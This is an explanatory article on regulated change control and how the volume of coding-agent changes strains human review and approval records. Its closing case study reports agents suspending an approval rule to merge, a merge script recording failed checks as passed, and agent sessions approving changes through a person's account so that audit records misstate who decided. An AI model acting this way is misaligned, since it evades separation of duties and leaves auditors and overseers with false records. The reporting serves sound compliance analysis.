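# Regulated change control and the volume of changes made by AI agents

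## What change control is and how many changes it handles

Change control is the procedure an organisation uses to describe, assess, approve, test and record changes to a system it must keep in a known state. That state, called the baseline, is the approved version of the system, against which people assess the next proposed change. Banks apply change control to their software, drug manufacturers to their production lines and aircraft makers to their designs. Financial regulators mostly call it "change management".

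These procedures were developed for changes made by people. An engineer wrote a change, a colleague who understood the system read it, and both were usually still there when an auditor came to ask about it. Coding agents are AI systems that write, test and submit software changes with little step-by-step direction, and they make both accountability and review harder. *Agentic process evidence* (Kainan and Hershman, 2026) points out that an agent's session ends and leaves no colleague to question. Kainan and Hershman both work for JFrog, a company that sells software-delivery tools. Some organisations also now accept thousands of agent-written changes a day, more than their staff could read. They can slow the agents until people keep up, supervise the process that produces the changes instead of each change, or have machines do most of the reviewing. Choosing sensibly between these options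 requires knowing what each step of change control is for and what the people who publish the large numbers have been counting.

### One change, from request to record

Suppose a bank automatically grants personal loans to anyone with a credit score of at least 640, and its credit-risk team wants to raise the threshold to 660 because it is worried about defaults. In the software, this may only require editing a single number.

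The team begins with a request, normally a ticket in a tracking system, which states what should change, why, and who wants it. The request guards against changes that nobody with authority asked for, including well-meant ones an engineer makes after an informal conversation. Everyone later in the process can also compare the finished work with the request.

Next comes the impact assessment, in which somebody works out what else depends on the lending threshold. It may be used in the letters that tell rejected applicants why they failed, the website's eligibility checker and the forecast of next year's lending. The new threshold may also exclude one group of applicants more than another, which is a legal question that the engineers are unlikely to spot. The assessment determines how much scrutiny the change gets. The glossary to *Implementing Technology Change* (2021), a review by the UK's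 Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), sets out the usual classes of change. A standard change is common, low-risk and authorised in advance. A normal change goes through the whole procedure. A major change carries high risk or high impact and usually needs approval from management and a change advisory board, which meets to review and authorise proposed changes. An emergency change, such as a repair during an outage, takes a faster route with some checks shortened. The new threshold would be a normal or major change, depending on how many applicants it affects.

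Next, someone who has the authority to accept the risk, and who did not request or build the change, approves it. Requiring a second person helps catch errors and prevent fraud. Otherwise, a developer working with a loan broker could lower the threshold for an afternoon and then restore it. The rule that whoever makes a change may not be its only approver is called separation of duties.

Testing checks that the change works as described in the ticket. The bank might run last month's applications through a copy of the system under both thresholds and confirm that applicants scoring from 640 to 659 now fail, that an applicant scoring exactly 660 passes, and that nobody else's result changes. Many firms test before approval so the approver can look at the results.

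Release puts the change into use at a planned time, with a prepared way to return to the old version, called a rollback. Some firms release gradually. In the FCA's example of a "canary" deployment, a tenth of the traffic goes to the new version first, and the share grows as the firm becomes more confident in it. This limits how many customers a fault can affect. Gradual release suits a redesigned web page better than a lending rule, because two applicants with the same score on the same morning could get different answers.

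The record keeps the ticket, the assessment, the approver's name, the test results and the time of release in one place. When a rejected applicant complains eight months later, the bank can establish which threshold applied on the day of the decision and who authorised it. Without the record, the bank also has no baseline, so the next team has to assess its change against a system that nobody can describe with confidence.

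### Where the regulator stands

The steps look much alike from one industry to the next. The regulator's place in them does not.

Some regulators must approve a change before a company makes it. In the United States, the maker of a high-risk medical device needs the Food and Drug Administration's consent before making a change that affects safety or effectiveness. A European bank that uses its own model to calculate its capital requirement needs its supervisor's permission to make a material change to that model. The new lending threshold would not normally need such permission, but rebuilding the credit score it relies on might, if the score also feeds the capital model.

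More often the firm approves its own changes under a procedure that the law prescribes. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) takes this approach for finance, and the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1774* (2024) sets out the details. Article 17, which the legal-text site Springlex (2024) reproduces, covers "all changes to software, hardware, firmware components, systems, or security parameters". The firm must verify that each change meets its security requirements, keep the people who approve changes independent of those who request and implement them, and assign responsibility for planning and testing. Under the simplified regime for certain smaller firms, Article 38 requires the firm to ensure that every change is "recorded, tested, assessed, approved, implemented, and verified", according to Advisera's *Commission Delegated Regulation that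 supports DORA regulation*. No official reviews a change to the lending threshold before it takes effect, but a bank breaks the rule if the developer who made the change was also the only person who approved it, even if the change was harmless.

Under a third arrangement, the regulator inspects how the firm managed its changes after they have been made. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks in the United States, gives its examiners a handbook for these inspections; OCC (2021) announced the current version of the booklet on retail lending. JD Supra's *OCC Publishes New Booklet on Retail Lending* reports that, under the 2017 edition, since replaced, examiners should consider changes in underwriting standards since the last examination. The move from 640 to 660 is such a change. An examiner might raise it months later as part of a wider judgement on the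 bank's lending, and might never open the ticket.

A bank can be subject to all three at once, for different systems. When the regulator must approve changes first, they can go no faster than its staff can review them. When the firm approves them, the limit is the number of changes its reviewers can examine properly in a given time. Inspection doesn't directly limit the pace, but the inspector sees a smaller fraction of the changes as volume grows.

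### The volume before coding agents

The regulated firms in the FCA's review made hundreds of changes a week on average in 2019, too many for a committee to weigh each one with care. The FCA collected that year's operating figures from 23 firms (eight wholesale, eight retail and seven insurers) and complete change logs from four more. It counted over one million production changes (changes to systems in live use), or about 35,000 per firm, which is roughly 670 a week or 140 every working day. An earlier trial with 2018 data found over 100,000 changes at just four firms.

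Most of those 140 changes were surely nothing like a new lending rule, because the FCA defines a change as the addition, modification or removal of anything that could affect IT services. Patching a server or revising documentation counts. But the major changes alone came to nearly 68,000, or about a dozen per firm per working day if the 23 firms made all of them.

Core systems do change slowly and deliberately. Most firms in the sample changed theirs between once a month and once a quarter. The two findings are compatible because a large financial firm runs many other systems, and one quarterly release can include many separate changes.

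Change advisory boards were among the main controls on major changes. They approved over 90% of the changes they saw, and at some firms the board did not reject a single change all year. The FCA suggested that many boards perform a "flight control" role, scheduling changes but providing little assurance. The approval rate is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because a team that expects hard questions will repair or withdraw a bad proposal before the meeting. The incident rate is stronger evidence, though not conclusive. About 2,600 major changes, or 3.8%, led to incidents, compared with 1.6% of all changes. Firms attributed the difference to complexity, and they may be right, since nobody compared similar changes with and without a board.

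Later accounts often cite the 1.6% incident rate alongside the FCA's totals of 13,767 incidents and a million changes, but the three figures are inconsistent. If 13,767 incidents are 1.6% of the changes, there were about 860,000 changes. The most likely explanation is that the rate covers only the 23 firms that supplied operating figures, while the million also includes the four that supplied logs. At the average of 35,000 changes per firm, those four would account for almost exactly the missing 140,000. The FCA does not state this, and its annex gives a different incident total of nearly 20,000. The rate is between 1.4% and 2%, depending on which totals are used. Any rate in that range supports the FCA's conclusion that the industry generally managed change effectively.

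Even a low incident rate produces many incidents when firms make so many changes. The 13,767 incidents come to about 600 per firm, roughly 80 of which customers could notice. Changes caused 24% of the incidents that firms classed as high severity, but only 7.4% of those that customers could notice.

Firms that released smaller changes more often had better results than firms with long release cycles, so frequent change did not seem to be the problem. But these firms also had more automation and less old technology, so the frequency itself may explain little of the difference. Firms that described more of their work as DevOps, a way of joining development and operations that tends to speed up releases, had a slightly higher failure rate, but the sample was too small for the FCA to draw a conclusion.

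### The volume with coding agents

Software companies usually count merges. A programmer or an agent submits a pull request, which is a proposed change to the shared code, and the change is merged once it passes the required checks and reviews.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published some of the largest figures. The company averaged around 2,500 merges a day in May 2026 and reported over 30,000 a day as of September (Anthropic, 2026). At the September rate, it merges as many changes in a little over a day as the average firm in the FCA's sample put into production in a year.

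The number of merges has grown, but the exact size of the increase is uncertain. *Redesigning source control at Anthropic* (Willison, 2026) describes the announcement's chart, which shows about 1,000 merges on a weekday in January, 6,000 to 8,000 by mid-July, about 17,000 in early September and a peak of 30,401 on 9 September. The headline figures give a twelvefold rise, but the May figure is an average and the September figure may describe the busiest days. Using 17,000 for September gives a rise of about sevenfold. The unit being counted also changed between late May and mid-July, when Anthropic replaced ordinary pull requests with "change requests" in its own review tool. If agents split their work into smaller pieces under the new tool, some of the growth comes from that splitting, which cannot be separated from more work in a count of merges.

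The numbers are smaller at other companies, but they are also rising. Spotify's monthly code changes more than doubled, which led the company to review its quality and reliability controls, according to InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026). At Honeycomb, which makes software monitoring tools, merges on the busiest weekdays rose from about 30 to about 74 as AI came to write over four-fifths of new code. Honeycomb's *30 to 70 PRs a Day* reports that incidents grew roughly in line with the number of changes.

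That last observation, from one company, matters for regulated firms. If the incident rate per change stays where the FCA found it and the volume of changes rises tenfold, the average firm goes from 600 incidents a year to 6,000, even if its change control works as well as before. Without help, it will probably work less well, because people still review changes at the same speed. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, found across 718 firms that code review becomes the bottleneck once agents arrive.

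In *Shipping 100+ PRs to production in a week* (2026), an employee of Imprint, a credit card company, reports using a fleet of agents to merge 170 pull requests in seven days in November 2026, up from 5 to 10 a week. About 150 of them went to production systems. That is more than a fifth of the number of production changes that an average firm in the FCA's sample made in a week with its entire staff.

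### Merges, releases and regulated changes

Anthropic's 30,000 merges a day and the FCA firms' 140 production changes a day are counts of different events, so the ratio between them does not mean that Anthropic handles two hundred times as much change. A change that matters in law is different from both a merge and a production change.

A merge accepts a change into the shared codebase but does not necessarily deliver it to users. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, 2026) describes the path of a typical change to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. After the merge, the new code sits behind a flag, a switch that controls who gets the feature. Anthropic's employees use it first, followed by customers who take the latest version and then those on the stable version. At Imprint, too, the 150 production changes had been deployed, meaning installed on live systems, but not necessarily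 released to customers. The remaining 20 merges were for internal tools and the like. A release may therefore come well after a merge, and it may include hundreds of merges or exclude all those from the previous week.

The count also depends on which code it covers. Anthropic's figures are for its monorepo, a single large repository. *Anthropic’s Scion* (Newman, 2026) explains that the entire company works in it. Research jobs also use its code, so a merge there may serve an experiment that is soon discarded. Claude Code, the product many outsiders would think of first, is in a separate repository and is not included in the 30,000. Counting pushes (uploads of one or more edits) instead of merges would raise the figures further. *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that GitHub, the largest host of shared code, logged 17.9 billion pushes and 1.3 billion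 merged pull requests in the year to September 2026, or about fourteen pushes per merge.

The legal significance of a change depends on what it does and which law applies. Raising the bank's threshold from 640 to 660 could take one merge, or none if the bank keeps the threshold as a setting outside the code. Imprint manages its configuration values this way, and an agent can read them all and propose an update, which a person in the right role has to approve. Engineers might also reorganise the whole lending system in 400 merges without altering the outcome of a single application. None of those merges would matter under consumer-credit law, but under Article 17 of the EU rules each would still be a change to software that needs an independent approver. A dozen merges by different teams may together change who gets a loan even though none of them would do so alone, which is a reason to test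 the combined system after merging as well as each change before.

A merge count measures demand for checking. Later changes build on merged code, so a person or an automated system has to check it when it is merged, whether or not it ever reaches a customer. The figures from Anthropic and Imprint therefore indicate how much work a regulated firm's reviewers would face if its agents worked at a similar pace, but not how much risk reaches the public.

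In Anthropic's case, they also come from outside the regimes described in this section. DORA binds financial entities, the OCC examines banks, and device law applies to devices, so these regimes generally do not cover an AI developer's training scripts, research code and internal tools. But a company with publicly traded shares must keep controls over the systems that produce its accounts, and DORA lets European supervisors oversee technology suppliers that they designate as critical to finance. Customers can also write change-control terms into their contracts, though the FCA's findings do not suggest that they have done this well. Outside teams did over 30% of the development work at the sampled firms, and most firms did not track the changes that third parties made. A bank that adopts a new version of an AI model has to put that adoption through its own procedure, but it may learn nothing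 about the thousands of merges behind the new version.

For an AI developer, regulated change control is mostly a template. The company can adopt the separation of duties and leave out the advisory board without having to justify this to an examiner. A bank whose agents make as many changes is legally required to have an independent approver and keep a record.

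## Approval of each change by a person

At the volumes the FCA found in 2019, a firm could have a person read and approve every change. If each review takes ten minutes, the average firm's 140 changes a day would take about 23 hours, or three people working eight-hour days. At the same rate, Anthropic would have needed about 52 full-time reviewers for its 2,500 merges a day in May and 625 for its 30,000 a day in September.

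Rojas (2026), in *An AI lab's code merges jumped from 2,500 a day last spring*, writes that the work arrives faster than any human team could review it. In headcount alone this is an exaggeration, since a large bank could employ 625 reviewers, but the bank would struggle to find and train 573 of them between May and September. A reviewer who doesn't know the system can do little more than check that the code looks reasonable.

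Hiring more engineers doesn't help if each new engineer also runs agents. Where colleagues approve one another's work, each has to review, on average, as many changes as they submit. An engineer who sets aside two hours a day can review twelve changes at ten minutes each. Reviewers therefore start to fall behind when the average engineer's agents submit more than twelve changes a day, whatever the size of the company. The Imprint employee who merged 170 pull requests in seven days averaged about twice that rate, and a colleague would have needed about 28 hours to review them all.

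Ten minutes is only a convenient assumption. It is too long for a corrected spelling mistake and much too short for a large pull request. *Scaling Code Reviews* (Appajodu and Boyapati) describes pull requests at the software company Salesforce that regularly exceed 20 files and 1,000 lines, for which ten minutes would leave less than 30 seconds per file. Review also takes the author's time. *Beyond Code Generation* (Bhati, 2026), a synthesis of research on coding agents, reports that authors at Google spend about an hour of active work getting the average change through review. An agent can take over much of that hour by answering comments and making the requested edits, but it can't take over the reviewer's ten minutes if the rule requires a person.

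### How delay grows before capacity runs out

Delays begin well before arrivals reach review capacity, the most that the available reviewers can examine properly, because changes don't arrive at even intervals. A reviewer with nothing to do at ten o'clock can't save that time for the six changes that come in at eleven. Queueing theory has a simple formula for the effect:

W = 1 / (capacity − arrivals)

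W is the average time from a change's submission to the end of its review, with capacity and arrivals both measured in changes per day. The formula assumes one queue and one reviewer, or a team that works like a single fast reviewer. It also assumes that changes arrive independently at a steady average rate, that nobody withdraws a change, and that the queue has no maximum length. Review times are assumed to be random and exponentially distributed, with many short reviews and a few very long ones.

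Under these assumptions, if the reviewer is busy for a share ρ of the time, the system holds ρ/(1 − ρ) changes on average. Dividing that number by the arrival rate gives W. If the reviewer can handle 100 changes a day and 80 arrive, ρ is 0.8, so on average the system holds four changes and each spends 4/80, or 0.05, days in it.

| Arrivals per day (capacity 100) | Average changes in the system | Average time in the system | In an eight-hour day |
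|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 4 | 0.05 days | 24 minutes |
| 95 | 19 | 0.2 days | 1 hour 36 minutes |
| 99 | 99 | 1 day | 8 hours |
| above 100 | grows without limit | grows without limit | – |

If 110 changes arrive each day and reviewers can handle 100, the backlog grows by ten a day. After 20 working days, about 200 changes are waiting, so a new one waits two days. A month later, the wait is four days.

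Agents break some of the formula's assumptions, mostly for the worse. If agents work overnight and submit all 80 changes by nine in the morning, the average change spends about 0.4 days in the system, eight times the figure in the table. In a large team that can handle 10,000 changes a day and receives 9,900, a change still waits only a few minutes before somebody picks it up, so managers get almost no warning before the backlog starts to grow.

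A fairly small increase in the number of changes can exceed a team's capacity to review them. Salesforce's trouble began when its code volume rose by about 30%. After the same increase, a team that could review 100 changes a day and used to receive 80 would receive 104.

### What teams do when review falls behind

A team that receives more changes than it can review has to let them wait, combine them into fewer and larger ones, read them less carefully, or let some through without review. *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders say the AI agents that...* (Kerner, 2026) summarises a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe by LeadDev, a publisher for engineering managers. In that survey, 45% of respondents named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in software delivery. The survey's sponsor, CodeRabbit, sells AI code review and benefits if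 managers believe that human reviewers can't cope. Madrona, a venture capital firm, reported a similar result in its own survey, *On to the Next Bottleneck*, in which 57% said that time in the review queue had become a bottleneck.

Longer waits for approval are the easiest response to see. In the LeadDev survey, 38% of respondents said reviews had slowed since they adopted AI tools, and 25% said reviews had sped up. In the same survey, 67% said pull requests had become larger. Some teams may be combining changes to get them through on one approval, but agents also write more code per task, and the survey doesn't separate the two causes. A larger change takes longer to read, so combining changes saves a reviewer much time only if the reviewer reads less of each one.

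Reviewers seem to be reading less. At Salesforce, changes took longer to get through review each quarter, yet the time reviewers spent on the largest pull requests levelled off or fell. Appajodu and Boyapati concluded that reviewers were no longer engaging meaningfully with the changes. They give no figures for the decline, and their article presents the review tool Salesforce built in response, but it is hard to see why the largest changes would need less and less reading. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026), which also announces a product, relays the same complaint from customers, whose pull requests often get "skims rather than deep reads".

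The LeadDev survey suggests that many developers review AI-generated code without fully understanding it. Of the respondents, 82% said developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before merging it. But 58% said they understand the intent of the code without understanding every detail, and another 11% said they mostly check that it runs and passes its tests. Only 18% said reviewers regularly have enough context to judge how far a change's effects could spread.

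*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation of how this happens. The researchers used a language model to label the claims in 3,100 web articles and Reddit threads, then built a causal model from the labels, largely by hand. In their model, a heavier load makes people read less deeply and reduces their willingness to read well. Polished code makes this worse because reviewers relax when code looks professional. Engineers also learn a system by reading changes closely, so skimming weakens a team's reviewers over time. The model is based on what practitioners say, including vendors and enthusiastic early adopters, and it can't show how many people skim. The researchers present it as a set of claims for others to test.

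Eric Brandwine, a vice-president at Amazon Security, told *The Register* that people who repeatedly approve agents' actions will do a good job, then an okay job, and "pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job" (quoted in Hembree, 2026, *Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing*). Brandwine compares them with hospital staff who stop responding to alarms after enough false ones. Hembree points out that Amazon sells agent services and would sell more if customers dropped the human checkpoint. Brandwine was also talking about single actions, such as running a command, which come faster than code changes and give a person less to think about. Even so, a reviewer who approves 48 changes in a day, nearly all of them fine, is in much the same position as the hospital staff.

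The evidence on bypassing review is more mixed. Agarwal and colleagues also examined public projects on GitHub and found that people had merged over half of agent-written pull requests in mid-2025 without any human review. By early 2026 the share had fallen to about 14%, the same as for human-written ones, so developers in their sample did not abandon review as volume rose. But a recorded review can be cursory, and another study they cite found that individual reviewers comment less and approve more as they get used to agents. In addition, 40% of agent-written pull requests were examined only by the developer who had set the agent to work, while the comparable share for human-written ones was 21.5%. Agents' work therefore gets less independent review than people's if that developer counts as the author, but more if the developer counts as an independent reviewer. For a bank under DORA, this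 classification also determines whether those changes broke the law.

For a regulated firm, skimming is probably the most dangerous of these responses. A backlog shows up on a dashboard and a merge with no approver shows up in an audit, but a skimmed change leaves the same name and time of approval as one studied carefully. Similarly, the FCA could not tell from an approval rate of over 90% how closely the change boards had examined the changes. Salesforce noticed the problem because it compared review time with the size of the change. In the LeadDev survey, 24% said their organisations track no measures of code review.

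### The case for slowing the agents

An organisation can also keep requiring a person to approve each change and limit its agents to the pace of its reviewers. Bhati treats this limit as a drawback, writing that having a human read every line "simply caps agentic throughput at human review capacity", but people who favour the requirement see the limit as its purpose.

Making changes slowly may itself protect a system. If a bank makes ten changes on Tuesday and its rejection letters go wrong on Wednesday, the engineers have ten possible causes to check. If it makes a thousand, they have a thousand to check, and some of the later changes will depend on the faulty one. A pause between changes gives a fault time to appear before other work covers it. A cap on changes also limits the number of incidents, which otherwise grows with the number of changes. The number of incidents per change may also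 be higher with agents. Osmani, an engineer who also co-wrote the Claude Code team's account of its reviews, cites figures showing about 24% more incidents per pull request as AI use increases, and reports that teams still require a human to sign off.

Many of the extra changes may also not be worth making. Bhati reports a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang of more than 100,000 GitHub developers, in which autonomous agents were part of a 180% increase in commits (saved edits to the code) but only a 30% increase in releases. Harjot Gill, CodeRabbit's chief executive, gave Kerner a plausible explanation for some of the excess. Product managers used to choose carefully what to build because engineers' time was expensive, he said, and "that gate is gone". A limit on agents would bring it back, because someone would again have to decide which changes deserved a reviewer's attention.

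The gap between commits and releases doesn't prove that the missing 150 points were waste. One release can contain many commits, and a release with twice as many repairs may be better. *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer* (Terkowitz, 2026) contains a memo in which Amazon's senior engineers call measures such as the number of code changes and reviews "deeply flawed", but add that these measures have so far correlated well with the results that matter.

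The simplest limit would be a cap on the number of changes awaiting review. Suppose a team can review 100 changes a day and allows its agents 20 open changes at a time. When 20 are open, the agents must stop submitting until a reviewer finishes one. A submitted change then clears review in about 0.2 days, even when the agents could produce thousands, because the excess work stays on a task list where a person can rank or delete it. The team would also have to limit the size of each change, or the agents would put more into each one. Bhati proposes a broader control system that gives agents freedom within budgets for cost, reliability and human attention, but presents it as a design for others to validate.

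Huxiu's *Anthropic通过Marlin项目用1000名软件工程师训练Claude Code提升代码质量* (2026) describes two open-source projects that already restrict agents, using rules rather than numerical limits. The programming language Zig refuses all AI-assisted contributions, which is easy to enforce and suits a project that sees mentoring new programmers as part of its mission. Linux accepts them if the contributor discloses the AI's part and a person reviews the code, signs it and takes responsibility for it. This loosely limits volume, since contributors can submit only as much as they are willing to take responsibility for.

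Evidence from before agents gives less support to the idea that slower change is safer. Forrester's *The New Change Management* reports that companies that sent every change to a change advisory board had no better availability and no fewer failed changes than others, although companies with effective change management overall had much better availability. The FCA's finding on small, frequent releases points the same way, though in both cases the explanation may be that well-run firms can move quickly without causing more failures. Even so, the findings show that a cap has to reduce the total number of changes, so that the bank's engineers have fewer possible causes to check when something fails. If the bank releases the same changes in monthly bundles, its engineers will have just as many to check, all from the same day.

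### What the delay costs

An example from Anthropic gives some idea of how much work could be slowed if a person had to approve every change. According to The Executive Brief's *Anthropic says 80% of its production code is Claude-written*, an Anthropic engineer used Claude in April 2026 to address a persistent class of errors in the company's API, the interface through which customers' programs call the model. Claude shipped more than 800 fixes, which cut the error rate by a factor of 1,000. The engineer estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same work.

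Approving 800 fixes at ten minutes each takes 133 hours, or about 17 working days for one reviewer and less than four for a team of five. That is a short time compared with four years. Human approval would have caused a much longer delay if the fixes had joined the back of a long queue, or if less useful work had used up a limit on open changes and kept the agent from starting. The delay therefore depends heavily on how well people prioritize changes before they reach the reviewers.

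Approval delays matter most for security fixes, because attackers can still use the hole while its fix waits. A queue that takes changes in order of arrival holds a security fix as long as any other change. Companies can largely avoid this delay by reviewing security fixes first. If reviewers can handle 100 changes a day and drop other work for each of five daily security fixes, those fixes spend 1/(100 − 5) days in the system, or about five minutes of an eight-hour day, however long the ordinary queue becomes. Most firms already have an emergency route that serves the same purpose.

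Putting urgent changes first has limits. Every team has a reason to call its own change urgent, and some ordinary repairs wait with the rest because nobody notices that they close a security hole. Agents that are good at finding vulnerabilities could also produce more than 100 genuine security fixes a day, too many for prioritization to help. A firm that insists on human approval would then have to choose which known holes to leave open, and it would be hard to defend that choice to a regulator by saying that a person had approved every change.

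### Amazon's approval rules

Amazon tightened human approval of changes in 2026, although reports disagree about what it required. A series of outages hit its retail site in early March. One on 2 March led to 120,000 lost orders and another on 5 March led to 6.3 million, according to reports collected in The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages*.

The best-known version of the new rule, and the most doubtful, is that junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior engineer's sign-off for AI-assisted changes. The *Financial Times* reported this, and Fortune (2026) and other outlets repeated it. Amazon said that reports of new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools were false. It said that only one of the outages involved an AI tool, which had given an engineer bad advice from an outdated internal wiki, and that AI-written code had caused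 none of them. But Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, recounts from the *Financial Times* that an early version of an internal document listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents, and that the phrase was removed before staff met to discuss the document. Roytburg also cites a CNBC report that Dave Treadwell, the executive responsible, promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the shop.

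*Business Insider*, also working from internal documents, reported that this friction came from a 90-day "code safety reset" at Amazon, according to NDTV's summary. The reset covered 335 systems that directly affect shoppers, and engineers had to get two reviews and document each change before deploying it. The Safety Mag adds that changes had to pass automated reliability checks. As described, these rules applied to changes to the listed systems whether or not an AI had helped, so the report of the reset and Amazon's denial can both be accurate. Amazon seems to have tightened approval based on what a change could break, regardless of who or what wrote it.

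If every change needs a second reviewer, a team that can review 100 changes a day can review only 50. If it receives 45 changes a day, the average time a change takes to get through review rises from about nine minutes to over an hour and a half. If it receives 60, the backlog keeps growing. Amazon limited the extra work by confining the reset to 335 systems and 90 days.

It is less clear that a second reviewer would have prevented the one outage that Amazon linked to an AI tool. Amazon said that an engineer's mistake had a wider effect than its systems should have allowed, which suggests a need for better limits on how much one mistake can affect. The reports of the reset were published when it began and give no results. Even if outages fell, it would be hard to credit the extra reviewer, because Amazon introduced the automated checks at the same time.

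## Records of who approved a change

An auditor who examines a change months later has to rely on the record of its approval. On GitHub, that record consists of an account name, the version of the change, the verdict and the time. The auditor infers from these details that a second person examined and accepted the change, as separation of duties normally requires.

If a manager in credit risk approves the bank's new lending threshold, the record should prove that the manager did not also make the change, had the authority to approve it, saw the version that went live and agreed to it beforehand. Kosli's *Deployment Approvals*, a control description from a company that sells compliance tools, adds that the approver should be someone who "both understands what is changing and accepts the risk of the change". GitHub's records are good evidence of which version was approved and when, but poor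 evidence that the approver understood the change, since they may only have skimmed it. The records identify the approver only if a single person, and no machine, uses each account.

The documents that companies give auditors may not test that condition. According to Richards's *ER-63 Pre-Kickoff*, the compliance company Thoropass requests evidence for separation of duties in the form of a list of the users who can put changes into production and screenshots showing that the code repository requires a separate approval before a merge. A company could supply both even if an agent did all the approving through a manager's account.

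### What SOC 2 and DORA require

DORA requires independent approval of every change. SOC 2, an audit standard for companies that provide services to other businesses, gives the company more discretion. Neither expressly requires the approver to be a person.

Companies use SOC 2 reports to show customers that they protect data and run their systems properly. The criteria for these reports come from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). Criterion CC8.1 in the AICPA's *2017 Trust Services Criteria for Security, Availability, Processing Integrity, Confidentiality, and Privacy* (2020) states that a company "authorizes, designs, develops or acquires, configures, documents, tests, approves, and implements changes" to meet its objectives. In 2022, the AICPA revised the guidance but not the criteria, according to EY's *AICPA revises guidance on applying its Trust Services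 Criteria* (2022).

CC8.1 lists approval as a step in making changes but doesn't say that each change needs its own approval. The guidance recommends a process for approving changes before implementation, but the AICPA doesn't require an assessment of whether a company has addressed every recommendation. CC8.1 also doesn't say that a person must give the approval. Elsewhere, the guidance allows both manual and automated controls, although it also recommends that competent staff with enough authority carry out controls.

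Under the SOC 2 guidance, management should develop alternative controls where separating incompatible duties isn't practical. *Key Updates to Trust Services Criteria for SOC 2 Reports*, from the audit firm Wolf & Company, reads the 2022 revision more strictly and advises that nobody should be able to approve or test their own work.

A company can commit itself to human approval through its own description of its controls. In a SOC 2 type 2 audit, the fuller type, the auditor tests whether the controls that management described worked throughout a period. If management wrote that a second engineer reviews every change, the company has to show that these reviews took place.

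DORA is stricter about which changes need approval. Article 9 of the act, reproduced in Advisera's *Article 9*, requires approval of all changes to a firm's information and communication systems, and managers must also approve the change process. Article 17 of the technical standards, which contains the rule on separation of duties, refers to "the functions that approve changes" rather than to people. The European Commission says in the preamble that changes carry risks "regardless of their scale", so a firm can't exempt a change because it is small. In an emergency, the firm may approve a change after putting it into use.

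Article 17 doesn't define "function". In a bank the word usually means a department or a role, which suggests people, but the article doesn't expressly rule out an automated approver that is independent of the requester. The Commission's stated aims are to prevent conflicts of interest and have changes evaluated objectively. A firm could argue that software does both, but its supervisor might read the word differently. *ICT Change Management under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA)* (Aquilina, 2026) gives the view of an official at Malta's financial regulator, who encourages firms to have their management body approve the scope, budget and risk tolerance of material changes. Those approvals would have to come from people, but the examples given are projects such as a move to cloud computing, which may involve thousands of merges.

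DORA's technical standards require each member of staff to have a unique account, firms to limit shared accounts as far as possible, and users to be "identifiable for the actions performed" at all times. A bank whose agents approve changes through an employee's account might therefore satisfy the wording of Article 17 but still break these rules.

### The Bashi AI study

An agent can use a person's account to approve changes even at a very small company. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) describes twelve weeks of development at Bashi AI, a London startup whose software reads borrowers' financial documents and drafts credit memos for lending funds. Manji is the company's technical lead. Bashi AI was preparing for a SOC 2 audit because prospective clients wanted to know how it protected their confidential documents. It had chosen approval by someone other than each change's author as its evidence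 for CC8.1.

The engineering team was Manji and two engineers, all of whom used agents. Manji ran many Claude Code sessions in parallel. Some wrote changes, one reviewed the engineers' changes and submitted approvals, and another merged changes. No agent had its own GitHub account, and Manji's sessions all worked through Manji's account, which could also alter the rules protecting the code.

The team merged 786 pull requests between 21 July and 16 October 2026, and Manji associated 657 of them with agents. Of those, 229 carried an explicit marker. Manji inferred that agents were involved in the other 428 because they came from the lead's account. Saved transcripts of agent sessions confirmed this for 330 of the 342 that Manji could check.

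Manji then tested each merge for what the study calls the core gate property. A merge has this property if, before it happened, an account other than the author's approved the exact revision merged and a required automated check passed on that same revision. Requiring the exact revision excludes approvals that later edits have made stale. Manji checked this in GitHub's stored records instead of assuming that GitHub had enforced the rule, so the test could also catch merges made while enforcement was off. The results below exclude 63 pull requests by a bot that updates third-party components.

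| Period in 2026 | Merges | Merges with the core gate property |
|---|---|---|
| Setup, to 27 September | 391 | 103 |
| Transition, 28 September to 2 October | 59 | 41 |
| Enforced, from 3 October, into the main branch | 263 | 263 |
| Enforced, from 3 October, into other branches | 10 | 4 |

The main branch is the shared version of the code, from which the company makes its releases. During setup, administrators could merge changes into it without approval, and 264 of the 391 merges had no approval from anyone but the author. The automated check, however, passed before 379 of the merges.

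During the transition, agents repeatedly suspended the approval rule for one merge at a time and then restored it, mostly under a recorded emergency procedure. Of the 18 merges that failed the test in that period, 14 received approval afterwards and four never did. A merge script also misread the test results and recorded four merges as having passed, when three had failed the check and no check had started on the fourth.

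All six failures in the enforced period came from one episode on 14 October, when an agent merged seven linked changes in 58 seconds. They went into working branches that the approval rule did not cover, so they did not violate it. The combined change still needed a new approval and a passing check before it could enter the main branch, and it got both.

### Approvals with no identifiable decider

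All 263 merges to the main branch had a valid approval. For 192 of them, an approval came from one of the two engineers' accounts. For the other 71 (27%), the only valid approval came from Manji's account, and the transcripts show that an agent session submitted every one. In 57 of those 71 cases, the change also carried agent markers. An agent had therefore both worked on the change and submitted the approval, but GitHub showed one colleague approving another's work.

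Manji personally decided to accept some of the 71 changes and had a session pass the decision on, and left others to sessions with instructions to review critically. Neither Manji nor GitHub recorded which were which, so nobody can now tell who decided on any given merge, or what share of the 71 had a human decision behind them.

Without a record of who decided to approve a change, the company can't prove whether it carried out the control it described. If nobody made that decision, it did not carry out the control. An auditor may not notice either problem, because the approvals look ordinary. By the end of the study, 43 of the 71 changes had reached production, but no auditor had examined them. Manji expects an auditor to look at changes in production and to assume that the technical lead approved these.

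The 192 approvals from the engineers' accounts aren't proof of human review either. Manji had no transcripts from the engineers' computers, and one engineer reported using agents to review changes.

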